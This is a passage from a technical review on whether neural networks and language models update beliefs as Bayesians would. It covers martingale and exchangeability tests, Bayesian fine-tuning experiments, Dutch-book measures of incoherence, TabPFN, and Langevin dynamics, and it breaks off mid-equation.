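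Later work kept the idea of a mixture and dropped most of the details. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) replaces the five concepts with a family of hidden Markov models that share one generating function. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* needs no hidden Markov models. It derives in-context learning from the result that the best predictor for any mixture of tasks is Bayesian and that, on average, no other predictor adapts faster to tasks from that mixture. This result is compatible with quite different calculations inside the network, including something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) keeps Xie and colleagues' setting but describes the calculation as kernel regression, which averages the examples' outputs and gives more weight to examples whose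 inputs resemble the new input.

For real text, any distribution counts as a mixture over concepts if we can choose the concepts afterwards, just as any forecaster counts as Bayes-optimal if we treat every possible text as a state. The claim that a model infers a hidden concept is therefore informative only if the concept can be identified from the model's forecasts.

### From exchangeable forecasts to a prior

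Besides his theorem about betting prices, Bruno de Finetti proved a representation theorem that involves no bets or preferences. He showed that an infinite sequence of observations, such as endless tosses of a coin, is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent sequences. In other words, its probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a hidden quantity at random and then made independent draws whose chances depend on it.

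The prior behind Laplace's rule can be recovered from the rule's predictions alone. After s heads in n tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If we use it to generate three tosses, zero, one, two and three heads each have probability 1/4. For n tosses, every possible number of heads has probability 1/(n + 1). As n grows, the share of heads therefore becomes uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this uniform distribution is the prior. The long-run share of heads plays the role of the coin's bias, even if a calculator generated the tosses and there was no coin.

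Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, turned this into a practical method. They trained a transformer on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases, had it generate many long sequences from an empty prompt, and recorded the share of ones in each. The distribution of these shares closely matched the uniform prior. When they started from a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros instead, it closely matched the exact posterior.

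This requires much less than Savage's theorem, because it needs only forecasts, which a language model supplies directly. The prior is also unique, because the probabilities of all finite sequences determine the distribution of the long-run share. A single forecast does not determine the prior. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and someone with a uniform prior over its long-run share of heads both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, and their forecasts differ only after they see the result.

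The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose a bag holds one red and one blue ball, and we draw both, one after the other. Red-blue and blue-red are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws can give red a probability of 1/2 and red-red a probability of zero. Nobody can check infinitely many forecasts, so tests on language models can only support approximate versions of the theorem's conclusion.

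### Correct conditioning that fails the martingale test

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token. Aswadi and colleagues point to the Ionescu–Tulcea theorem, under which the forecasts after every possible history determine exactly one probability distribution over endless sequences. In that distribution, the probability of heads after heads is P(heads, heads)/P(heads), which is the forecast the model gave after heads. Every next-token predictor, even a network with random weights, therefore conditions correctly on its own distribution over strings, and no experiment on its forecasts could show otherwise.

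A predictor can still fail to learn about a fixed hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias. Consider one that gives probability 0.7 to whatever came last. After heads, it forecasts heads with probability 0.7. Its next forecast for heads will be 0.7 if heads comes up and 0.3 if tails does, so the expected next forecast is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

This violates the martingale property, which requires the current forecast to equal the expected next one. But the predictor conditions correctly. Its forecasts are exactly right for a Markov model, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one and, in this case, has a 70% chance of repeating it.

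The equality fails because it compares forecasts of different tosses. It holds for successive forecasts of the same toss. After heads, the predictor gives a probability of 0.58 that the toss after next will be heads. One toss later, that probability will be 0.7 or 0.3, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, is again 0.58. Under exact conditioning, the probability of any fixed event has this property, whatever the model of the data.

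So a failed test on successive tosses refutes Bayesian models that treat the tosses as exchangeable, but not others. Aswadi and colleagues describe an important class of other models, which treat sequences as Markov exchangeable. The probability of such a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol. For example, heads-heads-tails-heads and heads-tails-heads-heads must have the same probability, but tails-heads-heads-heads may have a different one. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that if every symbol keeps coming back, a Markov exchangeable sequence is a mixture of Markov models. A Bayesian of this kind learns how often symbols repeat, and will usually fail the simple martingale test while it learns.

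*Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, says that any Bayesian predictor must satisfy exchangeability and the martingale property. It counts sensitivity to the order of examples as a violation. That is correct when the examples are exchangeable, but ordinary text is not exchangeable.

### Letting a model continue its own data

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models on data for which exchangeability is the right assumption. In their example, a company running a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. It asks a language model to generate results for the other 50 many times over, then averages the outcomes. The generated results contain no new information, so they should not change the average forecast. The order of the patients should not matter either.

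Falck and colleagues used three kinds of artificial data: coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts about patients. In the texts, each patient had a symptom with probability 0.5, and a disease with probability 0.7 if the symptom was present and 0.3 if not. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Given the observations, each model generated many continuations. The researchers checked whether the average drifted and whether later values related to earlier ones as they should, and compared the results with 95% intervals from an exact Bayesian model.

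When the models saw 50 tosses and generated 25 more, most stayed within the intervals. The main exception was GPT-4, at biases of 0.3 and 0.5. When they generated 100 more, the models fell outside the intervals more often. On normally distributed numbers with mean −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient data.

The researchers also checked whether uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank as the number of tosses grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

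Long continuations are a harsh test because, as Falck and colleagues note, a model may have a small chance of abandoning the task at each step. If that chance is 1%, the model abandons the task in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses and 63% of continuations of 100. The failures on shorter continuations are therefore better evidence. A different prior wouldn't explain these failures, because with enough data all well-behaved Bayesian models of independent draws give nearly the same results on these tests.

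Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results support this for the language models they tested, if "Bayesian" means using a Bayesian model that treats the data as exchangeable. They go too far when they write that a model which fails their tests is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning", since the predictor that gives 0.7 also fails. A drug company would still have good reason not to use a model that fails, because patients in a trial do not follow a Markov process.

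Language models' forecasts look more Bayesian when they are based on observed coin tosses than on tosses the models generate themselves. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models often start with a biased prior but then broadly follow Bayesian updates. Most of the remaining error came from the prior. The tosses in the prompt also influenced the forecasts more than an explicit instruction about the coin's bias did.

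*From Drift to Coherence* applies the test to multiple-choice questions instead of coins. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and the researchers read its probabilities for the options directly from its output. On a commonsense question, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt already contained five answers the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared.

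A stable average is weak evidence of coherence, as the paper acknowledges. The average forecast of the predictor that gives 0.7 after heads also settles. Starting after heads, it goes from 0.7 to 0.58, then 0.532, and so on towards 0.5. But this predictor never acquires the martingale property, because after every head its forecast is 0.7 while the expected value of its next forecast is 0.58. The researchers therefore also started from particular sets of earlier answers and compared the forecast for the next answer with forecasts for later ones. The gap between these forecasts shrank a great deal when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to make early forecasts match later ones.

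That result shows that training can produce predictive coherence, but a model could achieve it by ignoring its earlier answers. Ignoring them would be sensible, because a model's own guesses contain no new information about which option is right. Coherence didn't reliably improve calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. Llama was also less accurate on the commonsense questions when it used the repeated-answer format without the five starting answers (50%) than when it answered once in the normal way (78%).

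### Measuring how far beliefs move

Coin tosses and repeated guesses are unusual uses of a language model. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used ordinary sentences. One item concerns a speaker whose favourite author might be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Bayes' rule connects two quantities:

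log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)] = change in the log odds of Austen over Shakespeare

The left side is the expected update and the right side is the observed one. The researchers computed both from the probabilities a model gives to the words. Their Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of alternatives.

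The left side comes from texts that name the author first, while the right side compares the odds without the evidence to the odds in texts that give the evidence first. A model's distribution over strings therefore doesn't guarantee that the two sides are equal. They are equal only if swapping the two sentences leaves the relative probabilities of Austen and Shakespeare unchanged. So this too is a test of whether order matters, applied to pairs of sentences about the same person.

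Larger models did better. In the Llama 3 family, the coefficient rose from 0.66 at 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion, and in the Pythia family from 0.51 at 0.2 billion to 0.68 at 12 billion. Across all the models from five families, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of size was 0.91.

However, a correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the observed and expected updates, and the slope was below 1 for every model. Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion weights had a coefficient of 0.74 but a slope of 0.48, and its updates went in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. An earlier study by Lukas Fluri and colleagues, which measured the size of errors, had found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.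 Imran and colleagues suspect that the choice of measure explains the disagreement. They tested models of up to about 15 billion weights, before any training to follow instructions.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their beliefs can shift along the way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the starting belief predicts the direction of the shift. They used forecasting questions, debates from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference would accept a paper. A second language model read the beginning and end of each piece of reasoning and rated the belief expressed there between 0 and 1. The score is the slope b in

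final belief − initial belief = a + b × initial belief

With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains 0.08 more on average than one that starts at 0.1. He et al. call this pattern "belief entrenchment". They found it across models, subjects and prompts, and it was especially strong in GPT-4o and on forecasting questions.

This test avoids the main problem with the coin experiments because each belief concerns one fixed proposition, and a Bayesian should not expect such a belief to move in either direction, whatever their model of the data. But that expectation is calculated from the Bayesian's own probabilities, while the score depends on what actually happened. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.6 on events that happen 80% of the time and at 0.4 on events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will push the forecasts for the first group up and those for the second down, so the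 slope will be positive even if every update follows Bayes' rule.

He and colleagues also found that higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. This favours their explanation, because an overly cautious first forecast followed by sound updates should end in an accurate one. The score can also miss violations. If every belief rose by 0.1 during reasoning, the change would be perfectly predictable, but the slope would be zero.

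### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), the model must infer a simulated user's taste in flights. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, with 624 possible combinations. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. The researchers also wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 combinations and updates them exactly by Bayes' rule.

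They then fine-tuned three models, training one version of each on the users' true choices and another on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%.

| Recommender | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 |
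| Gemma 2 9B, trained on true choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 45 | 58 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Llama 3 70B performed best of the eight original models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of them improved little after the first round, and it didn't help much to have them write out their reasoning or to give them thirty rounds instead of five. Fine-tuned models also improved on hotel recommendations and on a web shopping task with real products.

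The model learns better from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even wrong ones, than from the true choices. In theory, the true choices should be enough, because the forecast with the lowest average loss on them is the posterior predictive, as in the known-prior experiments. But in the first round, the true choice depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, so it looks partly random to the model. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on what the model has also seen. The smaller Bayes gap after the same limited training, ten conversations per user, is plausibly due to this less noisy signal.

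Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the behavior and activations of the fine-tuned Gemma models. The model with Bayesian training agreed with the Bayesian Assistant on 84% of recommendations, and the model trained on true choices agreed on 69%. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model. They could recover approximate beliefs about the user's preferences from both models using linear functions of middle-layer activations, and more accurately from the one with Bayesian training.

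When they also inserted a different belief about the user into the Bayes-trained model, its recommendations shifted, although no single layer or token accounted for the effect. Transferring its beliefs into the other model closed part of the gap between the two models. These results are better evidence of a Bayesian mechanism than decoding alone. But how close a decoded belief was to the correct one did not predict how closely the model's probabilities for the three flights matched the Bayesian ones. The decoded beliefs therefore can't fully explain what the model recommends.

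Unlike the flight task, the tasks in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) require the model to choose its questions as well as learn from the answers. The researchers compared Bayesian teachers with Llama 3.1 70B, which solved a puzzle about a hidden circuit within 18 turns in 0.2% of episodes and asked the most informative question only 30% of the time. Models that learned from Llama nevertheless had the lowest validation losses of all the students, because its moves were the easiest to predict. A low loss in imitation training shows that a student agrees with its teacher, so it is evidence of Bayesian behaviour only if the teacher is Bayesian.

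### Probabilities that models state

The probabilities a model writes in its answers may differ from those it assigns to words, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) calculates the Bayesian coherence coefficient separately for models' stated and internal beliefs in games. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that the philosophical question of whether a model has degrees of belief comes first, because coherence requirements apply only to systems that have them. In their view, some language models do and others don't.

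In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson extracted degrees of belief from small models trained on artificial text. These degrees of belief were inconsistent overall at first, but became probabilistically coherent after the models trained on text they had generated. Imran and colleagues cite 2025 work by Daniel Paleka and others in which larger language models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

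In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that people had taken before the 2020 US presidential election, in which they estimated how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states and combinations of states. The researchers ran the test 553 times, each time with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the participants, and collected 43,134 probabilities.

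The probabilities of a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state should add up to 1. People's totals were off by 0.25 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.00004. GPT-5 did less well on combinations of events. In 18.8% of its answers about two events both happening, it gave the pair a higher probability than one of the events alone, compared with 58.5% for people. Such answers allow a Dutch book: if GPT-5 gives 60% to Trump winning Ohio and 65% to Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri, a bettor can buy the first bet from it for 60 cents and sell it the second for 65. In 18.7% of its answers about either or both of two events happening, GPT-5 gave a lower probability than it gave one of the events alone.

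The nearly perfect sums may be partly due to the set-up. GPT-5's prompt included its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When asked for Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, or the reverse, it could therefore subtract the earlier answer from 100. The result doesn't show that its answers would agree across separate conversations. The errors on combinations are harder to attribute to the set-up, although the instructions asked for intuitive first impressions, and asking for careful calculation might reduce them. The version tested dates from August 2025, and these error rates may not hold for the stronger models released since.

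## Networks that perform well without Bayesian updating

The three-step inference assumes that departing from Bayesian updating worsens performance. On a known distribution of tasks it always does, since the posterior predictive has the lowest average log loss, but the difference can be tiny. Suppose the right probability of rain is 0.5. A forecast of 0.6 raises the expected log loss by 0.02 nats, while a forecast of 0.51, with an error one tenth as large, raises it by only 0.0002. Training therefore puts little pressure on a network to remove small errors.

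*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, points out that under the classic arguments for Bayesian beliefs, an approximately Bayesian agent is irrational, with no scale for how close it comes to being Bayesian. To find out how much a departure from Bayesian updating hurts performance, researchers have to measure the departure and the performance separately.

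### Learning which lever is best

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among levers whose average rewards are unknown. A lever that has given high rewards is a good choice now, but trying a less familiar one may reveal something better. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a network called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on such problems. They generated random five-lever problems, gave the network a history of pulls and rewards from each problem, and trained it to predict which lever had the highest average reward. After training, the network takes the history of its own pulls and outputs a probability for each lever, and a program picks the next lever at random with those probabilities.

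Suppose there are only two levers. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Lever A pays out on the first pull. A is the better lever in 80% of training problems with this history, so the network with the lowest log loss gives A a probability of 0.8. Picking A with that probability has the same effect as Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method that draws a hypothesis from the posterior and pulls the lever that is best under it. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to Thompson sampling in bandits if the network fits the training distribution exactly.

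In experiments, DPT's cumulative regret, the total reward lost by pulling inferior levers, matched that of Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained the network to explore. UCB, which pulls the lever with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, also matched Thompson sampling's regret. UCB has no prior, so matching Thompson sampling's performance doesn't show that a network is Bayesian.

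Even a perfect DPT would not be an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose lever A is known to pay out 50% of the time, while lever B has a 0.6 probability of being a lever that pays out 60% of the time and a 0.4 probability of being one that pays out 10% of the time. B is probably the better lever, but its average pay-out rate is only 40%. With one pull left, an agent maximising expected pay-off would choose A, whereas a perfect DPT would follow Thompson sampling and choose B with probability 0.6.

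### Testing for posterior sampling

Real training never fits the distribution exactly. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small trained networks act as posterior samplers. Under its broad definition, a network is a posterior sampler if its action probabilities are the average, over the posterior, of a fixed rule that assigns action probabilities to each hypothesis. Any prior and any fixed rule of this kind are allowed. The paper derives two conditions that every such sampler must meet.

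The first condition is that irrelevant details of the history make no difference. If each lever pays out with a fixed probability, or if pay-offs are normally distributed with a known spread, the posterior depends only on the number of pulls and the total pay-off for each lever. Two histories with the same counts and totals must therefore lead to the same action probabilities.

Chen and colleagues changed histories in two ways that preserve these numbers. Sorting puts the pulls in order of pay-off, lowest first. Reward replacement swaps each lever's individual pay-offs for their average plus random noise that sums to zero, so 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 might become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers applied these changes to histories from 5,000 random problems at each of several lengths, and the average action probabilities shifted in every test.

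The second condition, the martingale property, requires the network's current probability of choosing a lever to equal the average of that probability after the network has continued the history with its own predictions. Here the property concerns one fixed question, which lever is best, so it avoids the complication that arises when successive forecasts are about different coin tosses. DPT can't continue a history because it doesn't predict pay-offs, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that can. DPT′ learns to predict the best lever and its pay-off, and GDPT learns to predict the next pull and pay-off in histories produced by Thompson sampling.

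The researchers generated 5,000 continuations from each starting history. DPT′ failed every test. GDPT failed in all but two settings, where the p-values were 0.099 and 0.094. Both settings used levers that pay 0 or 1 and histories the network had collected itself.

The results for DPT′ are hard to interpret, because even a perfectly trained version could fail. Suppose one lever pays out half the time, and another pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. An ideal DPT′ gives each lever a 0.5 probability of being the best. When it picks the uncertain lever, it predicts a payout with probability 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5, because its training labels included this lever's pay-offs only when the lever was the best one. After one simulated pull, the average probability it gives the uncertain lever of being the best rises from 0.5 to 0.59. GDPT doesn't have this particular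 problem, because it learns from the pay-offs of whichever lever was pulled.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity to order explained the failures. In DPT and DPT′, they removed positional information, let attention run in both directions, and averaged over the history at the end. Sorting then had no effect. The experiment used only levers with normally distributed pay-offs. On these, the networks still failed every reward-replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test. The researchers conclude that order is not the main source of the failures. They couldn't make the same change to GDPT, because it would have given the network access to the pulls it was supposed to predict.

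### How large the departures are

Many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with 5,000 samples even a small departure from exact posterior sampling can produce a tiny p-value. Suppose sorting changes a lever's probability by half a percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of five points between histories. The standard error of the average is then 0.07 points, which puts the shift seven standard errors from zero and gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹². A p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ would require an average shift of only about half the standard deviation. These tests show that the networks are not exact posterior samplers, which nobody should have expected them to be, but a p-value alone doesn't measure how far off they are.

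The altered histories are also unusual. Pay-offs that never fall from one step to the next almost never occur in training. Reward replacement used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the normally distributed pay-offs in training. An exact Bayesian who knew the spread would ignore both differences. A network may make errors on such histories and still perform just as well on ordinary ones.

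In some settings, the networks apparently performed well without Bayesian updating. With normally distributed pay-offs, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. DPT′'s loss was also close to that of Thompson sampling when it had to choose a lever from a history it was given. Both networks' action probabilities still differed from those of Thompson sampling, which is possible because many differences in probability have little effect on pay-offs. For example, if two levers pay out 70% and 69% of the time, moving a tenth of the pulls from the better lever to the worse one lowers the average pay-off by 0.001 per pull.

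Lee and colleagues reported that the plain DPT matched Thompson sampling in cumulative regret, but Chen and colleagues found a gap. So the evidence that a network can depart from Bayesian updating while losing little performance comes from the DPT variants, in particular settings.

### A Dutch book against updating

A bettor can exploit a forecaster whose probabilities on a single day are inconsistent with each other, as the section on preferences and bets explained. Even if the probabilities are consistent on each day, the forecaster can lose money if changes in them from one day to the next are predictable.

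Suppose a forecaster says on Friday that the probability of rain on Sunday is 0.6. On Saturday the forecaster will look at a barometer, which seems equally likely to rise or fall. The new forecast will be 0.2 if it rises and 0.8 if it falls, so the expected Saturday forecast is 0.5. A bookmaker who knows this proposes three trades, each at a price the forecaster considers fair:

1. On Friday, the forecaster pays 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains on Sunday.
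2. Also on Friday, the bookmaker pays the forecaster 50p for a promise to hand over, on Saturday, whatever such a ticket is then worth.
3. On Saturday, the forecaster hands over 20p or 80p, and the bookmaker gives it straight back in exchange for a rain ticket from the forecaster.

The two tickets cancel out on Sunday. The forecaster has lost 10p, whatever the barometer and the weather did.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate the largest sure loss of this kind. They require the forecaster always to have enough money to cover the contracts they have sold. In the example, the forecaster must be able to pay £1 after losing 10p and so needs £1.10 at the start. The loss is therefore 1/11 of the initial wealth, or about 9%. In general, the largest share a bookmaker can be certain of taking is

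TV/(1 + TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the current forecast and the expected future forecast, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0.1 in the example. The bound is zero only if the two forecasts agree, a condition called predictive coherence.

As the distance shrinks, the sure loss falls much more slowly than the training penalty. At a distance of 0.01, the bookmaker can take about 1%, roughly a ninth as much as before. But if 0.5 is the right forecast, the extra log loss falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. A network can therefore be close to the minimum training loss and still be exploitable.

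A forecaster who is open to exploitation won't necessarily lose money. The bookmaker needs to know in advance how the forecaster will update, and the forecaster has to accept every trade at exactly the stated price. If the forecaster demanded a margin of 4p on each trade, they would make 2p on the three trades instead of losing 10p. The argument also doesn't show which forecast is wrong. Friday's probability of 0.6 might be right and the Saturday forecasts wrong, or the other way round.

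### The incoherence ratio

To compare models, Reason and colleagues define the incoherence ratio, which measures how much of a model's updating is predictable in advance. They draw possible new data from the model's own forecasts, update the model on each draw, and record how the forecast changes. If Δ is the average change and V is the variance of the changes around that average, the ratio is

Ψ = ‖Δ‖²/V

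The rain forecast changes by +0.2 or −0.4, so the average change is −0.1 and each change is 0.3 from that average. Squaring these gives a ratio of 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. A coherent model has a ratio of zero because its expected change is zero. A ratio of 1 means the predictable part of the updating is as large as the part that depends on the data. For forecasts of numbers, Reason and colleagues turn each probability distribution into a list of features and apply the same formula.

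The calculation needs no test data or exact Bayesian for comparison, but the ratio doesn't measure how much money a bookmaker could take. If the rain forecaster were going to say 0.49 or 0.51 on Saturday, the average change would still be −0.1, so the largest sure loss would still be 9%. But the ratio would be 100, because the barometer would make almost no difference to Saturday's forecast. The size of the ratio also depends on the problem, so it is only safe for comparing models on the same data.

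### TabPFN

TabPFN, the prior-fitted network for tabular data, is trained to imitate Bayesian prediction. Reason and colleagues tested two variants on eight datasets, and one or the other had the lowest log loss on seven of them. On all five classification datasets, TabPFN's incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact posterior over a model's parameters with a bell curve around their most probable values. The table shows the results for one dataset, where the task is to classify silhouettes as one of four kinds of vehicle.

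| Model | Log loss | Incoherence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact Bayesian | 0.434 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression, Laplace approximation | 0.449 | 0.007 |
| TabPFN, most preprocessing off | 0.340 | 0.142 |
| TabPFN, default preprocessing | 0.348 | 0.248 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.840 | 0.883 |

The exact Bayesian model is coherent, but it is less accurate than TabPFN because it uses logistic regression, which can represent only simple relationships. A coherent model as flexible as TabPFN might be more accurate still, so this result doesn't show that incoherence helps. Reason and colleagues note, however, that making a model that flexible exactly coherent is currently intractable.

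TabPFN's coherence depends partly on details that hardly affect its accuracy. On a credit risk dataset, changing the preprocessing raised the ratio from 0.071 to 0.425, while the log loss rose only from 0.497 to 0.512. These figures come from a single split of each dataset, because TabPFN is slow to run. A formal test never rejected coherence, but the researchers stopped after 128 updates and had estimated that most datasets would need more.

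In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) tested whether TabPFN has a weaker property than the exact martingale one. This property allows forecasts to drift as TabPFN extends the data with its own samples, as long as the total drift stays finite. In a simulation with up to 1,100 observations, TabPFN did not strictly meet this condition, but the individual changes were so small by the end that Ng and colleagues couldn't tell real drift from rounding errors.

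They then used TabPFN's continuations to measure uncertainty. They let it add 500 rows to a dataset, fitted a simple regression to the result, and repeated this 100 times to see how much the coefficients varied. They used this variation to build sets meant to contain the right coefficients 95% of the time. The sets did so in 90% to 100% of repetitions on nine real regression datasets, but in only 78% to 91% on four artificial classification problems.

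TabPFN often did better than a standard Bayesian method in these experiments, but the Bayesian method's prior weakens the comparison. It was a bell curve fitted to the same data, which counts the data twice and makes the method's sets too small. TabPFN's own coverage is better evidence that its failures of coherence, whatever their size, did little harm in this use.

Applications that need coherent updates can use the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025). It keeps TabPFN's first forecast and replaces all later updates with a simple formula that has the martingale property. The simulated outcomes then become exchangeable in the long run, so de Finetti's theorem gives an implicit prior. Nagler and Rügamer prove that the result depends mainly on the first forecast, so the method still relies on the network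 for its accuracy.

### Choosing which data to gather

Incoherence causes problems when someone has to act now based on forecasts the model will make later, for example when deciding which measurement to pay for. It can't affect a forecast that is used once and never updated.

One way to value a measurement is to subtract the uncertainty expected after it from the uncertainty of the current forecast. Another is to use the same formula but replace the current forecast with the expected future forecast. The two values are equal for a coherent model. For the rain forecaster, who says 0.6 now, the barometer is worth 0.249 bits by the first formula and 0.278 by the second. Suppose a satellite image would lead to a forecast of 0.88 or 0.32, with equal probability. The average of these is 0.6, so both formulas value the image at 0.254 bits. The image is therefore worth more than the barometer by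 the first formula but less by the second.

Reason and colleagues studied this choice in 1,000 artificial classification problems, using eight approximate models that did not include TabPFN. Each model chose one of ten small batches of data. The two formulas always gave the same answer for an exact Bayesian method, but they gave different answers in 26% to 80% of decisions for the approximate models.

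Incoherence therefore changed many decisions, but not always for the worse. The formula based on the current forecast led to worse results on average for every approximate model, but it made the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements, depending on the model. The amount by which a disagreement worsened the result was almost uncorrelated with the incoherence ratio (0.01) and weakly correlated with the model's error before the update (0.21). When the researchers averaged over each model's disagreements, the correlation across the eight models was 0.24 for the ratio and 0.90 for the error.

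Two of the models had almost the same ratio, about 0.01. One was a transformer trained on synthetic tasks, and its forecasts were about as accurate as the exact Bayesian method's. The two formulas gave different decisions in 26% of its cases, with an average loss of 0.0035 nats per differing decision. The other, a network with a separate bell curve for each weight, was much less accurate. Its formulas gave different decisions in 80% of cases, with a loss of 0.030 nats per differing decision. These losses compare two formulas applied to the same incoherent model, so they don't show how much better a coherent version would have done.

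In another experiment, incoherence hurt performance. Reason and colleagues used a regression model that treats its parameters as independent even when the data link them. Starting with 25 data points, the model chose 100 more, one at a time. With the formula based on the current forecast, its average log loss was 0.270 nats higher than with data chosen by exact Bayesian inference. Random choice did better, with a loss 0.156 nats above that baseline, and the other formula came within 0.008 nats of it. But when the researchers reduced the noise in the data, the other formula did no better than random choice.

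### Where incoherence would cost more

Most of these experiments involve a single update or choices made one step at a time. Reason and colleagues suggest that the effects may compound when a system plans through a sequence of actions and updates. If each update moves a forecast by one percentage point in the same predictable direction, the forecast behind a plan that spans ten updates will move by ten points. The system may carry out the first half of the plan and then abandon it, without having learned anything that justifies the change. If the errors go in different directions, they may largely cancel out. Training a network on forecasts alone doesn't penalise it for failed plans, so a low log loss is weak evidence that it will plan well.

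A similar risk arises when a model chooses which data to gather, because each choice affects what it learns next. A model that overestimates the value of one kind of measurement may keep selecting it and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

An adversary could make even small departures costly by repeating the bets. Someone who loses 1/11 of their wealth in each round has lost 61% after ten rounds. Money pumps exploit inconsistent preferences similarly. To exploit a deployed network, the adversary would need to predict its updates, perhaps by experimenting on a copy, and would need the network to keep trading at its own prices. An automated trader might meet both conditions, at least until its owner noticed the losses. A network that classifies vehicles makes no trades, so nobody can take money from it this way, even if it is incoherent.

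## Gradient descent as sampling from a posterior over networks

The experiments so far have tested networks that were already trained. If training is roughly like drawing at random from a posterior over the weights, we could use Bayesian theory to predict which networks it is likely to produce, even if none of them updates on its inputs as a Bayesian would.

### A training method with an exact posterior

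One training method, Langevin dynamics, does sample from a posterior, given small enough steps and enough time. It is gradient descent on the whole training set with two additions. At each step, weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and Gaussian noise pushes it slightly in a random direction. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, write the change in a weight θ as

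Δθ = −η(γθ + ∇L) + √(2Tη) ξ

Here η is the step size, γ is the strength of weight decay, and ∇L is the slope of the mean squared error L over P training examples. ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise.

The weights never settle, but after a long run the probability of finding them in any given region stops changing. As η shrinks towards zero, the density of this stationary distribution becomes proportional to

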